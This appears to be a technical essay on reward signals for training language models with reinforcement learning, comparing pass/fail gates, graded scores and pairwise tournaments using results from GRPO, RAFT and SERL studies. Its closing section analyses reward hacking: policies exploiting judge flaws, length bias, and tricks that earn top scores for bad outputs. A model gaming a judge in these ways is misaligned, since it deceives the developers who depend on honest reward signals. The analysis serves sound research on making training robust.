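There are 40,320 ways to rank eight drafts without ties, so a full ranking carries up to $\log_2 40{,}320$, or 15.3 bits, while eight pass/fail verdicts carry at most 8 bits. Comparing every pair takes 28 judge calls, while scoring each draft once takes 8. Each comparison involves two drafts, so for reports of 5,000 words, the judge reads 280,000 words to compare every pair and 40,000 to score each report once.

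Many of the 28 comparisons are redundant if the judge is consistent, because if draft A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. An efficient sorting method needs at most 16 comparisons to rank eight items. With an inconsistent judge, the extra comparisons help average out mistakes. The next section discusses tournaments, which also reduce the number of calls.

Eight scores can also produce a ranking, but how informative that ranking is depends on how much the drafts differ in quality. Suppose a judge's scores for the same draft vary with a standard deviation of one point. The judge will put two drafts that are truly three points apart in the right order 98% of the time. If they are one point apart, that falls to 76%, and if they are equally good, their order is random. A full ranking of eight similar drafts nominally carries 15.3 bits, but most of those bits are noise.

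A simple model makes this more precise. Assume that true quality and the judge's random error both follow normal distributions, with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$. A score then carries

$$\frac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_e^2}\right)$$

bits about quality. If the error is a tenth as large as the spread in quality, this is 3.3 bits, while a pass mark at the median leaves about 0.9. If the error is as large as the spread, the score carries 0.5 bits and the pass/fail verdict 0.28. With the accurate judge, keeping the score instead of reducing it to a verdict gains 2.4 bits per draft. With the noisy judge it gains about 0.2.

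Making the scale finer is even less useful once its steps are as small as the noise in the judge's scores. Rounding to whole points adds an error with a variance of about 1/12. If the judge's own error has a variance of 1, replacing a 10-point scale with a 100-point scale removes only about 8% of the total error variance. Extra grades are useful when the drafts differ by more than the judge's scores vary on rereading the same draft.

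GRPO can also amplify noise. Suppose eight drafts are equally good, but the judge scores one of them 8 and the others 7. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the higher-scored draft gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38, the same values as if one draft had passed and seven had failed. With a pass mark of 7, all eight drafts would pass and the policy would not change, which is correct because the drafts are equally good.

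Leaving out the division by the standard deviation reduces the damage. The lucky draft's advantage would then be 0.875, about a quarter of what the draft that scored 9 gets in the original example. Xiong and colleagues found that this division brought little benefit on mathematics. Purely random errors also tend to cancel over many groups, although they slow learning. But if errors favour a particular feature, such as length, they do not cancel, and the policy learns to produce that feature.

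### Averaging repeated votes

A developer can reduce random error by having the judge vote pass or fail on the same output several times and averaging the votes. Suppose the judge passes draft A on 75% of readings and draft B on 50%. With one vote per draft, half of all comparisons are ties. If a tie counts as half a win, A wins 62.5% of the time. With eight votes per draft, A wins 85% of the time. The average of eight votes is a graded reward with nine possible values, like the one Kenton and colleagues used.

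Each additional vote on a draft adds less information than the one before, because the standard deviation of the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of votes. If the drafts' chances of passing are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one vote gives 0.28 bits about a draft's chance and eight votes give 1.11 bits, four times as much information for eight times as many judge calls. Using those eight calls on eight different drafts would give 2.2 bits in total. New drafts are therefore a better use of judge calls than repeated votes if drafts take little compute to write. A long research report may take far more compute to write than to judge, which favours repeating the votes.

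Arcadia Alignment's method uses the judge's probability of answering "yes" as the score, so it gets a graded signal from a single call. But if the judge reasons before it answers, that probability depends on the reasoning it wrote in that call. Averaging over several separate calls makes the score depend less on any one piece of reasoning.

The developer can still set a pass mark for the average. If a draft needs at least five passing votes out of eight, the gate accepts draft A 89% of the time and draft B 36%, compared with 75% and 50% for a single vote. Neither use of the votes corrects an error that the judge makes every time, such as missing an invented source.

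### Imitation and policy gradients with the same verdicts

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* claims that imitating a model's own successes works less well than policy gradients. The essay's explanation is that the reward produces gradients only towards success, while imitation also trains the model on every incidental word. That can't be the whole reason, because a policy gradient also acts on every word of the output. The policy gradient of the average reward is

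$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big].$$

If $r$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the rejected outputs drop out of the sum, and each accepted output contributes $\nabla \log \pi(y)$, as it does in imitation. If the outputs are fresh samples from the current policy, one step of imitating the accepted ones therefore moves the policy, on average, in the direction that most increases its pass rate.

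Subtracting the group mean, as GRPO does, gives some drafts negative weights and makes each step less random, but it doesn't change the average direction of the update for a given prompt. If nearly every draft passes, imitation makes the wording of whichever drafts were sampled more likely, and these effects cancel out only over many samples. GRPO gives the passing drafts advantages near zero in that case.

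The two methods differ more when training makes several passes over the same samples, because imitation keeps training the model towards a fixed set of outputs that the current policy no longer generates in the same proportions. The gap should therefore be small when both methods use fresh samples and larger when imitation reuses old ones, and the experiments so far fit this pattern.

Xiong and colleagues took prompts from a set of about 860,000 math problems and sampled four answers per prompt from the current policy. They tested several methods on two models, giving every method the same right/wrong verdicts. The table shows average accuracy over three math benchmarks.

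| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT (imitate correct answers) | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4% | 28.5% |

RAFT++ also trains only on correct answers, but it adjusts for changes in the policy during training on each batch. It weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability at sampling time, and limits that ratio. On the Qwen model, this adjustment added 3.8 points, while moving from RAFT++ to GRPO, which also uses the wrong answers, added only 0.2. On the LLaMA model, the differences were 1.7 and 0.8 points.

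Reinforce, an older policy-gradient method, gave every correct answer a weight of +1 and every wrong one −1 in this experiment. It did worse than RAFT++ on both models, even though it also used the wrong answers. To find out why GRPO did better than Reinforce, Xiong and colleagues added parts of GRPO to Reinforce one at a time. The largest gain came from dropping prompts on which every answer was wrong, and the paper concludes that this is GRPO's main advantage over Reinforce. Dropping prompts on which every answer was right did little by itself. Reinforce-Rej drops both kinds and matches GRPO.

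One of its results does not fit that conclusion well. Subtracting the group mean also gives a weight of zero to groups in which every output is wrong, but this change alone did not raise the reward, and it moved the policy further from its starting point. Some other difference between the variants may therefore also matter.

Dropping all-wrong groups also can't explain why GRPO finished ahead of imitation, since imitation never trains on a prompt without a correct answer. The loss of variety described in the previous section is a more likely cause. RAFT++ slowed down after about 100 iterations, and the paper attributes this to training without wrong answers, because penalising them, as GRPO does, keeps the policy exploring. Allowing a token's probability to rise by up to 28% in an update before clipping, instead of 20%, partly remedied the slowdown without using wrong answers. It kept the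 answers more varied and improved RAFT++ late in training.

### One hundred prompts and one draw of samples

Chaudhry compared the methods with far less data, training Qwen3-4B-Base on 100 prompts or fewer, with three runs per condition. The prompts were generated arithmetic puzzles with integer answers that a program checks. In one puzzle, the model has to take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the multiples of 8, square them, reverse the digits of each square and give the median of the results.

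Chaudhry tested imitation, which the paper calls rejection-sampling fine-tuning, by drawing 192 answers per prompt once from the starting model and training for several passes on the correct ones. GRPO drew new answers from the current policy at each of its 300 steps. On the easy and mixed prompt sets, each method had 19,200 judged answers. A third, curated set contained only the 73 mixed prompts for which the starting model got one to seven of eight answers right. The starting model solved 67.3% of the test puzzles.

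| Training prompts | Imitation | GRPO | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 points |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 points |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points |

With the same number of verdicts on the mixed prompts, GRPO gained 11.5 points and imitation gained 2.3. Poor tuning of imitation is unlikely to explain the gap, because Chaudhry did 27 tuning runs for imitation and used a single published recipe for GRPO. GRPO's longer answers reached the length limit more often, and answers that reach the limit score zero. Even if every cut-off answer from imitation counted as right and every one from GRPO as wrong, GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points. The comparisons on the easy and mixed sets are less secure in one respect, because Chaudhry added them after seeing the test results.

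The curated set was used to test whether GRPO outperforms imitation because it effectively ignores prompts that are too easy or too hard. If so, training by imitation on only the prompts in between should have closed much of the gap. Imitation scored 2.7 points lower when trained on the curated prompts than when trained on the full mixed set, although re-running the same model on another machine can produce a difference close to this size.

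Chaudhry also tested whether the age of the samples mattered by repeating the filtering for three rounds on the curated prompts, sampling from the latest policy each time. This raised imitation's accuracy to 70.1%, recovering 3.2 of the 10.9 points. That gain, too, is only slightly larger than the variation between machines. The three rounds also used more optimizer steps and training samples, so fresher samples may not account for all of the gain.

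The remaining 7.7 points reflect several differences between the methods. GRPO trained on wrong answers, compared answers within a group, refreshed its samples 300 times instead of three, used a higher learning rate and, on the curated set, had more judged answers. Both methods used pass/fail verdicts throughout, as in Xiong and colleagues' experiments. The gap is therefore evidence about the learning method, but it can't show whether either model would have learned more from graded scores.

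Most of GRPO's advantage came from the hard puzzles. The starting model solved 29% of them, compared with 23% to 30% after imitation and 41% to 58% after GRPO. Part of the reason may be that the imitation training data included every correct answer, and easy prompts produce far more of those. Hard prompts made up 34 of the 100 in the mixed set but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 accepted answers. Chaudhry notes that limiting the number of answers kept per prompt might narrow the gap, but did not test this.

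GRPO made the model reliably solve puzzles it had previously solved only occasionally, but it did not make the model solve puzzles it could not solve before. One would expect this from training on verdicts, which carry so few bits. With 64 attempts at each of 100 puzzles, the starting model solved 98% at least once, and the GRPO models solved about 96%.

### Do the rejected outputs matter?

In *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of rejected outputs by comparing GRPO with a version that set every negative advantage to zero but was otherwise the same. They trained three small models on 1,800 grade-school math problems, giving one point for a correct answer and a tenth of a point for correct formatting.

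The effect of removing the penalties depended on the model. On five English mathematics benchmarks, the half-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 19.8% before training, 25.6% after full GRPO, and 17.0% after GRPO without the penalties. In that last run, its answers shrank to almost nothing within 20 steps. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 37.3% with the penalties and 35.7% without them, and a one-billion-parameter Llama model reached 20.1% with them and 19.8% without.

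Carrino and colleagues conclude that negative feedback is indispensable, but their results support this only for the smallest model. Penalties made little difference to the accuracy of the other two. They also tested RAFT, which reduced the smallest model's accuracy to 8.7%. Their version keeps the highest-scoring answer for every prompt, so when all eight answers are wrong, it trains the model to imitate a wrong one. A gate would have rejected all eight, so this result is little evidence about gates.

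Zhu and colleagues trained models separately on each half of the right/wrong signal. According to Chaudhry's summary, reinforcing only the correct answers made a single attempt more likely to succeed but reduced the number of problems the model could solve when given many attempts. Penalising only the wrong answers often matched full GRPO.

A search found no similar comparison on open-ended tasks that used the same judge and pass mark for imitation and for GRPO. Some of the mathematics results should carry over, because they don't depend on having an answer key. A fixed pass mark would fill the training set with reports on the easier prompts, as it did with puzzles. Keeping the same number of reports per prompt would prevent that. Reusing old samples would also widen the gap between the policy and the drafts it imitates, whatever the task.

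The size of GRPO's lead is much harder to predict for essays. Each of Chaudhry's puzzles has one right answer, and 192 samples contained a correct solution for 95 of the 100 mixed prompts. An essay prompt has so many acceptable answers that 192 samples would miss nearly all of them, so imitation could narrow the policy sooner. But the developer can choose a pass mark that about half the drafts reach, and then far fewer prompts would have almost no accepted drafts to imitate.

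## Are comparisons a better reward than scores for open-ended outputs?

A judge that scores a long report has to decide what counts as a 7, and it may apply a different standard to the next report. If it compares two reports instead, it only has to decide which is better. Several research groups have therefore replaced scores with comparisons as the reward, mostly for reports, stories, summaries and images. Models trained on comparisons have usually done better than those trained on scores, but the lead is small on some tasks and comparisons take much more computation.

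### From verdicts to a reward

In the all-pairs design, the reward is the win rate from the first section. A draft $i$ that wins $w_i$ comparisons in a group of $K$ gets

$$r_i = \frac{w_i}{K-1}.$$

Comparing every pair of $K$ drafts takes $K(K-1)/2$ judge calls, or 28 for eight drafts. The earlier example counted a tie as half a win, but Yang and colleagues tell the judge to select exactly one winner. If the judge can't distinguish two drafts, its choice is arbitrary.

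Their tournament, in which the winners of small groups collect a point and advance, needs fewer calls. If draft $i$ has $s_i$ points after $M$ tournaments, its reward is

$$r_i = \frac{s_i - \min_j s_j}{\max_j s_j - \min_j s_j}.$$

The judge cannot declare a tie within a group, but drafts often finish with equal points and then get equal rewards. Yang and colleagues tested the knockout in pairs, which takes seven calls for eight drafts, and also groups of four in which two drafts advance, which takes three calls. For eight drafts, the judge makes 8 readings if it scores each draft once, 12 in one tournament in fours, 14 in one knockout in pairs, and 56 if it compares all pairs.

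A single knockout ranks drafts crudely. Half the drafts lose in the first round and get no points, and one time in seven the second-best draft is one of them because it faced the best. Repeating the tournament averages out the effect of random pairings, but the average reward does not approach the win rate. The table shows the rewards each design approaches over many repeats if the judge is perfectly consistent.

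| True rank | All pairs | Knockout | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After GRPO normalises these rewards, the knockout gives the best draft an advantage of +2.32 and the second-best +0.61. Comparing all pairs gives them +1.53 and +1.09. The knockout is therefore closer to best-of-n, which keeps only the best draft. Groups of four reward the top two drafts equally.

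Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SERL*, use a third design, based on the Copeland method from voting theory. That method ranks candidates by how many head-to-head contests they win, so it still produces a result when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. SERL samples $N = 4$ outputs per prompt and asks for $K = 4$ separate judgments on each of the six pairs. An output's reward is its share of all the votes:

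$$R_i = \frac{\text{votes won by output } i}{K \cdot N(N-1)/2}.$$

This takes 24 judge calls per prompt, and judging eight outputs would take 112. A two-to-two vote counts as a tie. An output that wins every vote gets a reward of 0.5 because it appears in only half the pairs, but GRPO's normalisation removes that constant factor.

### Tournaments on research reports

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write long research reports using web search. A larger model from the same family, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged the reports. Before training, GPT-4o wrote five to seven criteria for each prompt, and every reward design used the same criteria. The policy wrote eight reports per prompt, and a report earned an additional point if it followed the required format.

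They compared the tournament with three other rewards. In holistic scoring, the judge reads all the criteria and gives the report one score from 0 to 10. In rubric-by-rubric scoring, the judge scores each criterion in a separate call, and the reward is a weighted average in which a critical criterion counts three times as much as an optional one. The third reward is the all-pairs win rate. The table shows overall scores on Deep Research Bench, a benchmark of research tasks. GDPO is a variant of GRPO that normalises each part of a reward separately before adding the parts.

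| Reward | After one epoch | After two epochs | After one epoch, different evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.13 | – | 14.12 |
| Holistic score | 38.60 | 32.14 | 30.45 |
| Rubric by rubric | 42.79 | 41.20 | 24.22 |
| Rubric by rubric, GDPO | 40.61 | 50.71 | 33.53 |
| All pairs | 46.25 | 50.57 | 35.50 |
| Tournaments | 41.17–52.28 | 46.04–55.09 | 38.64–43.06 |

The tournament row gives a range because Yang and colleagues tried ten settings, combining two group structures with five repeat counts (four settings in the last column). Their headline gain of 4.52 points is the lead of the best of the ten after two epochs over all pairs. GDPO scored slightly higher than all pairs, so the lead over the strongest baseline is 4.38 points. The ten settings average 51.8, about one point above GDPO, and four of them scored below it.

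The number of knockouts per prompt had no consistent effect. Two, three and four knockouts gave 52.96, 47.81 and 55.04 after two epochs. There is no obvious reason for three to be so much worse than both two and four, and each figure comes from a single training run, so much of the variation may be chance. The paper reports very small standard deviations for some models, but these come from grading the same trained models three times and don't show how much results would vary between training runs.

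Four knockout tournaments use 28 pairwise verdicts, the same number as comparing all pairs, so comparing these two runs tests the effect of how the verdicts are combined. The two designs scored about the same after one epoch (46.33 and 46.25), but the knockouts led by 4.5 points after two. The knockouts may have done better because they put more emphasis on the best draft, or because of the order in which the drafts were presented. The tournament shuffles the drafts before each round, and the paper describes no such step for all pairs.

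In the first two columns, the evaluator is the same model that supplied the training reward, so a policy that had learned to match its preferences would score well. The last column uses Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, which was not used to train these models. All four tournament settings still beat every baseline, which is the best evidence in the paper that the gains are real. Rubric-by-rubric scoring with ordinary GRPO fell from best to worst among the score-based rewards, so much of its apparent gain was probably specific to the training judge. The new evaluator is also from the Qwen family, so it may share some of the training judge's preferences.

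The differences were smaller on HealthBench-Professional, a benchmark of medical questions. The untrained model scored 47.26. Training gave scores of 48.21 to 50.55 with score-based rewards, 51.69 with all pairs, and 51.05 to 52.54 with knockouts. Comparisons still did better than score-based rewards, but only one of the four knockout settings beat all pairs.

Comparisons also made training much slower. The score-based runs took 11.5 hours on average, while comparing all pairs took 88.6 and the knockouts took between 59.7 and 73.1. Even a single knockout per prompt took five times as long as scoring, although it makes fewer judge calls than holistic scoring. Yang and colleagues gave every method the same number of training steps, not hours. In the time it took to compare all pairs, a score-based run could have scored every report several times and averaged the results, but they did not test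 whether that would have closed the gap.

### Do small score differences create false advantages?

The damage from maximising scores is easy to see in image generation. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, on eight images per prompt. When the reward was a score from the HPSv2 model, the score kept rising while the images became badly oversaturated from about step 160. Training on scores from another model, UnifiedReward, pushed the images towards an unnaturally dark style.

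Wang and colleagues blame what they call the illusory advantage. Images made from the same prompt often get nearly identical scores, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation of those scores, which turns a trivial difference into a large advantage, as in the previous section's example of eight equally good drafts. Training then optimizes the policy for whatever small quirk of the reward model caused the difference. They instead reward each image with its win rate against the other seven from the same prompt.

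To separate the effect of the reward's form from that of the judge's quality, they converted UnifiedReward's scores into win rates and trained on those. The reward model and its ranking of the images stayed the same, and only the spacing between the images' rewards changed. The drift towards dark images shrank substantially. The table compares this run with the others. Gemini-2.5-Pro, which supplied no training reward, graded the first benchmark, UniGenBench.

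| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.30 | 62.92 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from the same scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from direct comparisons | 69.46 | 70.53 | 6.52 |

Direct comparisons beat scores by 5.84 points on UniGenBench, but only 0.70 of those points came from converting the scores into win rates. The other 5.14 could come from comparing images side by side or from a better judge, because the direct comparisons also used a different judge model, UnifiedReward-Think. The evidence that win rates reduced the drift towards darkness is mainly sample images. The automatic measures barely reflect this drift, since the model that drifted had a higher aesthetic score than the untrained one.

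Small standard deviations are also only part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues derive that the size of the update is proportional to one over the standard deviation, which is true if the gaps between scores stay fixed. But the standard deviation is small because the gaps are small, and the two effects cancel. Suppose four images score 2, 3, 4 and 5, and four others score 3.02, 3.03, 3.04 and 3.05. GRPO gives both groups the same advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The problem is that a group with trivial differences influences the policy as much as a group with large ones.

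Win rates don't solve that problem, because both groups have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 and so get the same advantages as before. Converting scores to win rates changes the update only when the gaps between scores are uneven. If the last image scored 3.35 instead of 3.05, its advantage would rise to +1.73 with scores but stay at +1.34 with win rates. In a group of eight, one outlying score can get an advantage of up to 2.65, compared with 1.53 for the top win rate. This limit on outliers probably explains much of the reduced drift, because an image whose score is inflated by a quirk of the reward model can no longer dominate its group.

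Yang and colleagues' experiment included Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With holistic scores, Dr. GRPO did worse than GRPO after one epoch (35.95 against 38.60) and better after two (37.38 against 32.14). With rubric-by-rubric scores, it did worse both times. None of these runs scored close to all pairs, so the division is unlikely to be the main reason that scores did worse than comparisons on research reports. However, Dr. GRPO also changes how the update treats an output's length, so these results don't isolate the effect of the division.

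Wang and colleagues also tested random errors by flipping 10% of the pairwise verdicts during training. The UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. This is what one would expect, because an image with a true win rate of $w$ then has an average win rate of

$$0.9w + 0.1(1-w) = 0.1 + 0.8w.$$

The images keep the same order on average, and GRPO's normalisation undoes the shrinkage. The test provides little evidence about errors that always favour the same feature. In an experiment on mathematics, described in a later section, a pairwise reward led to faster reward hacking.

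### Verdicts that depend on the order

The order in which a judge reads two outputs can also affect which one it prefers, an error that can't occur when it scores a single output. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave three models each pair of edited images in both orders and checked whether the model preferred the same image both times.

| Judge | Verdict changes with the order | Average accuracy |
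|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.1% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 25.5% | 65.8% |

Qwen3.5-9B did no better than guessing, since a judge that tossed a coin would contradict itself on half the pairs and be right half the time. The other two judges were each right on about 71% of the pairs where they didn't contradict themselves. This figure follows from the table because each contradictory pair contributes one right and one wrong verdict. The larger of the two is more accurate overall only because it contradicts itself less often. A developer who asks for both orders and treats contradictions as ties would get about equally accurate verdicts from either model, but fewer from the smaller one. Using both orders doubles the number of calls, to 56 for eight drafts.

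SERL builds this check into its reward by reversing the order of each pair for half the judgments, so a judge that always picks the second output splits two–two and favours neither. When Ou and colleagues trained a version without the swap, its judge came to favour whichever output came second, and the resulting model won 42.5% of comparisons against the full method on summaries and 48.7% on stories. Order effects therefore matter for text too, though Bai and colleagues' rates for images may not carry over to essays.

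In SERL, Qwen3-8B is both the policy and the judge, and training rewards it for verdicts that agree with the overall ranking. That ranking comes from its own votes, so this reward favours consistency whether or not the votes are right, and a judge that always preferred the longer answer would earn nearly the maximum reward.

Judges that compare outputs side by side can reward surface features such as length. SERL counts a comparison only if the winner's length is within 20% of the loser's, and it gives more credit to shorter winners. Summaries stayed at around 600 tokens with this rule but grew past 1,000 within a few iterations without it. The experiment had no version that used scores, so it cannot show whether comparing makes this bias worse.

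SERL's final evaluators were separate from its training judge. GPT-4o, which saw each pair in both orders, preferred the trained model to the original on 62.8% of summaries and 61.5% of stories. The trained model's stories were 21% longer, which may have helped them win. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general questions, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 52.4% to 59.9% although answers became slightly shorter, so length cannot explain that gain.

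Ou and colleagues also compared SERL with two other methods in which a model judges its own outputs. SERL won 59.5% of comparisons on summaries and 55.2% on stories against Self-Rewarding, which scores outputs one at a time. It won 55.2% on summaries and 50.5% on stories against Online-DPO, which compares outputs in pairs. The smaller lead over the pairwise method fits the view that comparisons help, but the three methods also use different training algorithms, which could explain the difference.

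### Scores have weaknesses of their own

An unreliable comparison can still be better than a score that doesn't separate the outputs. Bai and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, which did no better than guessing on edited images, on pairs of generated images from two benchmarks. When it scored the images one at a time, it gave both the same score in 40.9% of pairs on one benchmark and 56.6% on the other. Its accuracy was 54.6% and 53.5%, counting each tie as half right. When it compared the images directly, its accuracy was 66.1% and 64.5%.

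Bai and colleagues' solution is to train the judge on comparisons and then have it give scores. They first trained Qwen3.5-9B on about 48,000 annotated examples to write criteria for an image, check each one and give a score. They then trained it on about 4,000 pairs with a known preference, rewarding it when it scored the preferred image higher by a set margin. Ties fell to 12.2% and 20.7%, and accuracy with ties counted as half rose to 68.4% and 63.9%. The 63.9% is slightly below what the untrained model achieved by comparing images, but scoring eight images takes only eight calls.

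An earlier version of the reward kept increasing as the gap between the two scores grew, and training pushed the scores towards the ends of the scale. With the fixed margin, the reward stops increasing once the preferred image's score is ahead by that margin.

Better training of this kind may also slow the loss of contrast between scores that Yang and colleagues expect as a policy improves. When Bai and colleagues used their judge to train an image-editing model, the standard deviation of rewards within a group fell by 14.9% over 300 steps, compared with 50.5% for EditScore-72B, a judge eight times larger. This approach needs preference data from a source more reliable than the judge, and such data is harder to obtain for long reports than for images.

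### When every draft is bad

Comparing reports within a group cannot show that the whole group is bad. If all eight reports cite invented sources, their win rates still average 0.5, and the least bad report gets an advantage of +1.53. A pass/fail gate would reject all eight. Switching back to scores doesn't fix this in GRPO, which still gives the best of eight terrible reports a positive advantage.

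Scores do have the advantage that developers can use them to track progress. A rising average score means the judge rates the reports as better than before, whereas the average win rate stays at 0.5 throughout training. Yang and colleagues say they therefore could not tell from the tournament reward when training had converged, so they used a separate benchmark.

Adding an absolute reward to the comparison restores some of this information. Yang and colleagues add a point for correct formatting to a tournament reward that never exceeds 1, so a badly formatted report that beats every other can at most equal a correctly formatted one that loses every time. Wang and colleagues added a score for how well an image matches its prompt, and the UniGenBench score rose from 69.46 to 70.02, but image quality fell slightly.

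Win rates don't measure diversity. Eight near-copies of one good report have the same average win rate as eight different reports. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) therefore combines a pairwise reward with a way of increasing diversity within the group.

GRPO can cancel a diversity reward. In a group of two, the outputs are equally different from each other, so a reward for being different adds the same amount to both and disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) found that GRPO with groups of two ignored diversity, as this predicts. Raising the weight on diversity from 0.25 to 2 even made the outputs more alike, and the average distance between them fell from 0.193 to 0.147.

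The outputs of the paper's alternative, Team-GRPO, became more different as the weight rose, as intended. On open-ended prompts, with ten samples per prompt, it produced about two more distinct answers than GRPO when trained with groups of two, and 1.3 more with groups of eight. With groups of two, individual answers were somewhat worse. That may be a good trade-off for brainstorming, but less so for a user who wants one good report.

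## How do models game a pass mark, and when does pass/fail protect?

A gate can reject a whole group of bad drafts, but it also accepts some bad drafts, and the policy learns from those as readily as from good ones. The harm depends less on how many bad drafts pass than on whether the policy can learn to write more of them.

### What gets past the mark

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are good, and the judge accepts 90% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones. The gate then accepts 90 good outputs and 90 bad ones, so half of the training set is bad even though the judge classified 90% of the outputs correctly.

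If $t$ is the true-accept rate and $f$ the false-accept rate, the gate changes the odds that an output is good as follows:

$$\text{odds among accepted outputs} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{t}{f}.$$

Here the factor is 9, which turns odds of 1:9 into 1:1. Halving the false-accept rate would double the factor, while accepting every good output would raise it by only 11%. A developer therefore gains more from reducing false accepts, which is one reason to add a debate.

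*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) notes that LLM judges tend to credit wrong answers, while rule-based checkers tend to reject right ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that an LLM verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on one set of math problems. If 100 of 1,000 answers were right, a verifier with those error rates would accept 84 right answers and 302 wrong ones. The survey also covers rubrics, which are closer to open-ended work. In a rubric test, a weak judge had 10.3% false accepts on medical criteria and 19.8% on science criteria, measured against a panel of stronger models.

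A second round of training can correct these mistakes or preserve them. If the judge errs at random on each reading, the odds that an accepted output is good rise from 1:1 to 9:1 in the second round and 81:1 in the third, when about 99% of accepted outputs are good. If the judge instead always accepts the same kind of bad output, such as an essay that confidently cites invented statistics, further rounds change nothing, as an earlier section showed, and half of the accepted outputs stay bad. An audit before training would find the same two error rates in both cases.

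Across their survey, Gupta and Joshi find that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the policy can learn to trigger can stall it or make it collapse. In one arithmetic experiment, a checker wrongly accepted answers that contained a particular word, and the policy's accuracy fell to 0.6%, versus 85.6% under a clean checker. When a flaw of this kind worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

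Naturally occurring mistakes in pass/fail tests can be less harmful. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied incomplete code tests that accept some wrong programs but still separate right from wrong on average. The share of false accepts did not grow during training in any of the paper's three sets of runs.

### When learning reverses

If the judge accepts bad outputs more often than good ones, the factor $t/f$ is below one, and each round of imitation makes the policy worse. GRPO reverses at the same point. A good output earns $t$ on average and a bad one $f$, so if the group's rewards have standard deviation $\sigma$, their average advantages differ by

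$$\frac{t-f}{\sigma}.$$

*Rate or Fate?* tested this by adding artificial errors to the verdicts while training a three-billion-parameter model on Python programming. Accuracy rose when $t-f$ was positive and fell when it was negative. In the paper's theory, errors only slow learning as long as the difference is positive. At a difference of 0.5, training should take roughly twice as many steps as it would without errors.

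That prediction assumes unlimited training without a KL penalty. Gupta and Joshi report that random errors also lower the final accuracy when there is a fixed training budget or a penalty. They add that false accepts did more damage than false rejects in the same programming experiments. At a difference of 0.3, the model scored 14.6 when most errors were false accepts and 16.0 when most were false rejects, compared with 20.8 without errors.

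A calculation suggests why. Suppose a strict judge passes 40% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones, while a lenient judge passes 90% and 60%. The difference is 30 percentage points for both. Under imitation, the strict judge multiplies the odds of a good output by 4 and the lenient one by only 1.5. Under GRPO, with one output in ten good, the gap in average advantage between good and bad outputs is 0.89 for the strict judge and 0.62 for the lenient one. The lenient judge passes so many bad outputs that a pass carries little information.

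Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found a much smaller asymmetry. They randomly changed the verdicts in a programming task and recorded the best score each run reached. With 5% false rejects and 5% false accepts, the score was 0.892. It was 0.896 with 50% false rejects and 5% false accepts, and 0.878 with those rates swapped. The lowest score, 0.781, came when both rates were 50%, which made the verdicts uninformative. The researchers used the same random seed for all of these runs, and they warn against concluding that either kind of error is generally preferable.

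The two rates can also change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without reference answers whose false-accept rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as the model writing the answers got stronger. Even if the verifier had accepted 90% of good answers throughout, the difference between the two rates would have fallen from 0.58 to 0.07. Developers therefore have to measure both rates on the current policy's outputs. For essays, experts have to grade outputs repeatedly because there is no answer key.

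### Raising the mark

Raising the pass mark improves the average quality of accepted outputs, but by less than their scores rise, because high scores are partly error. Suppose quality and the judge's random error both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of one point. The top tenth of outputs by score average 2.48 points above the mean, with 1.24 points from quality and 1.24 from error. If the gate accepts only the top hundredth, the average score rises to 3.77 points above the mean, and quality again accounts for half of that, or 1.88 points.

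The result changes if some errors are much larger than the rest. Suppose one output in a thousand uses a trick that always earns the top score, but the true quality of these outputs is two points below average.

| Gate accepts | Accepted outputs that use the trick | Average true quality of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1% | +1.21 |
| Top 1% | 10% | +1.52 |
| Top 0.2% | 50% | +0.19 |
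| Top 0.1% | 100% | −2.00 |

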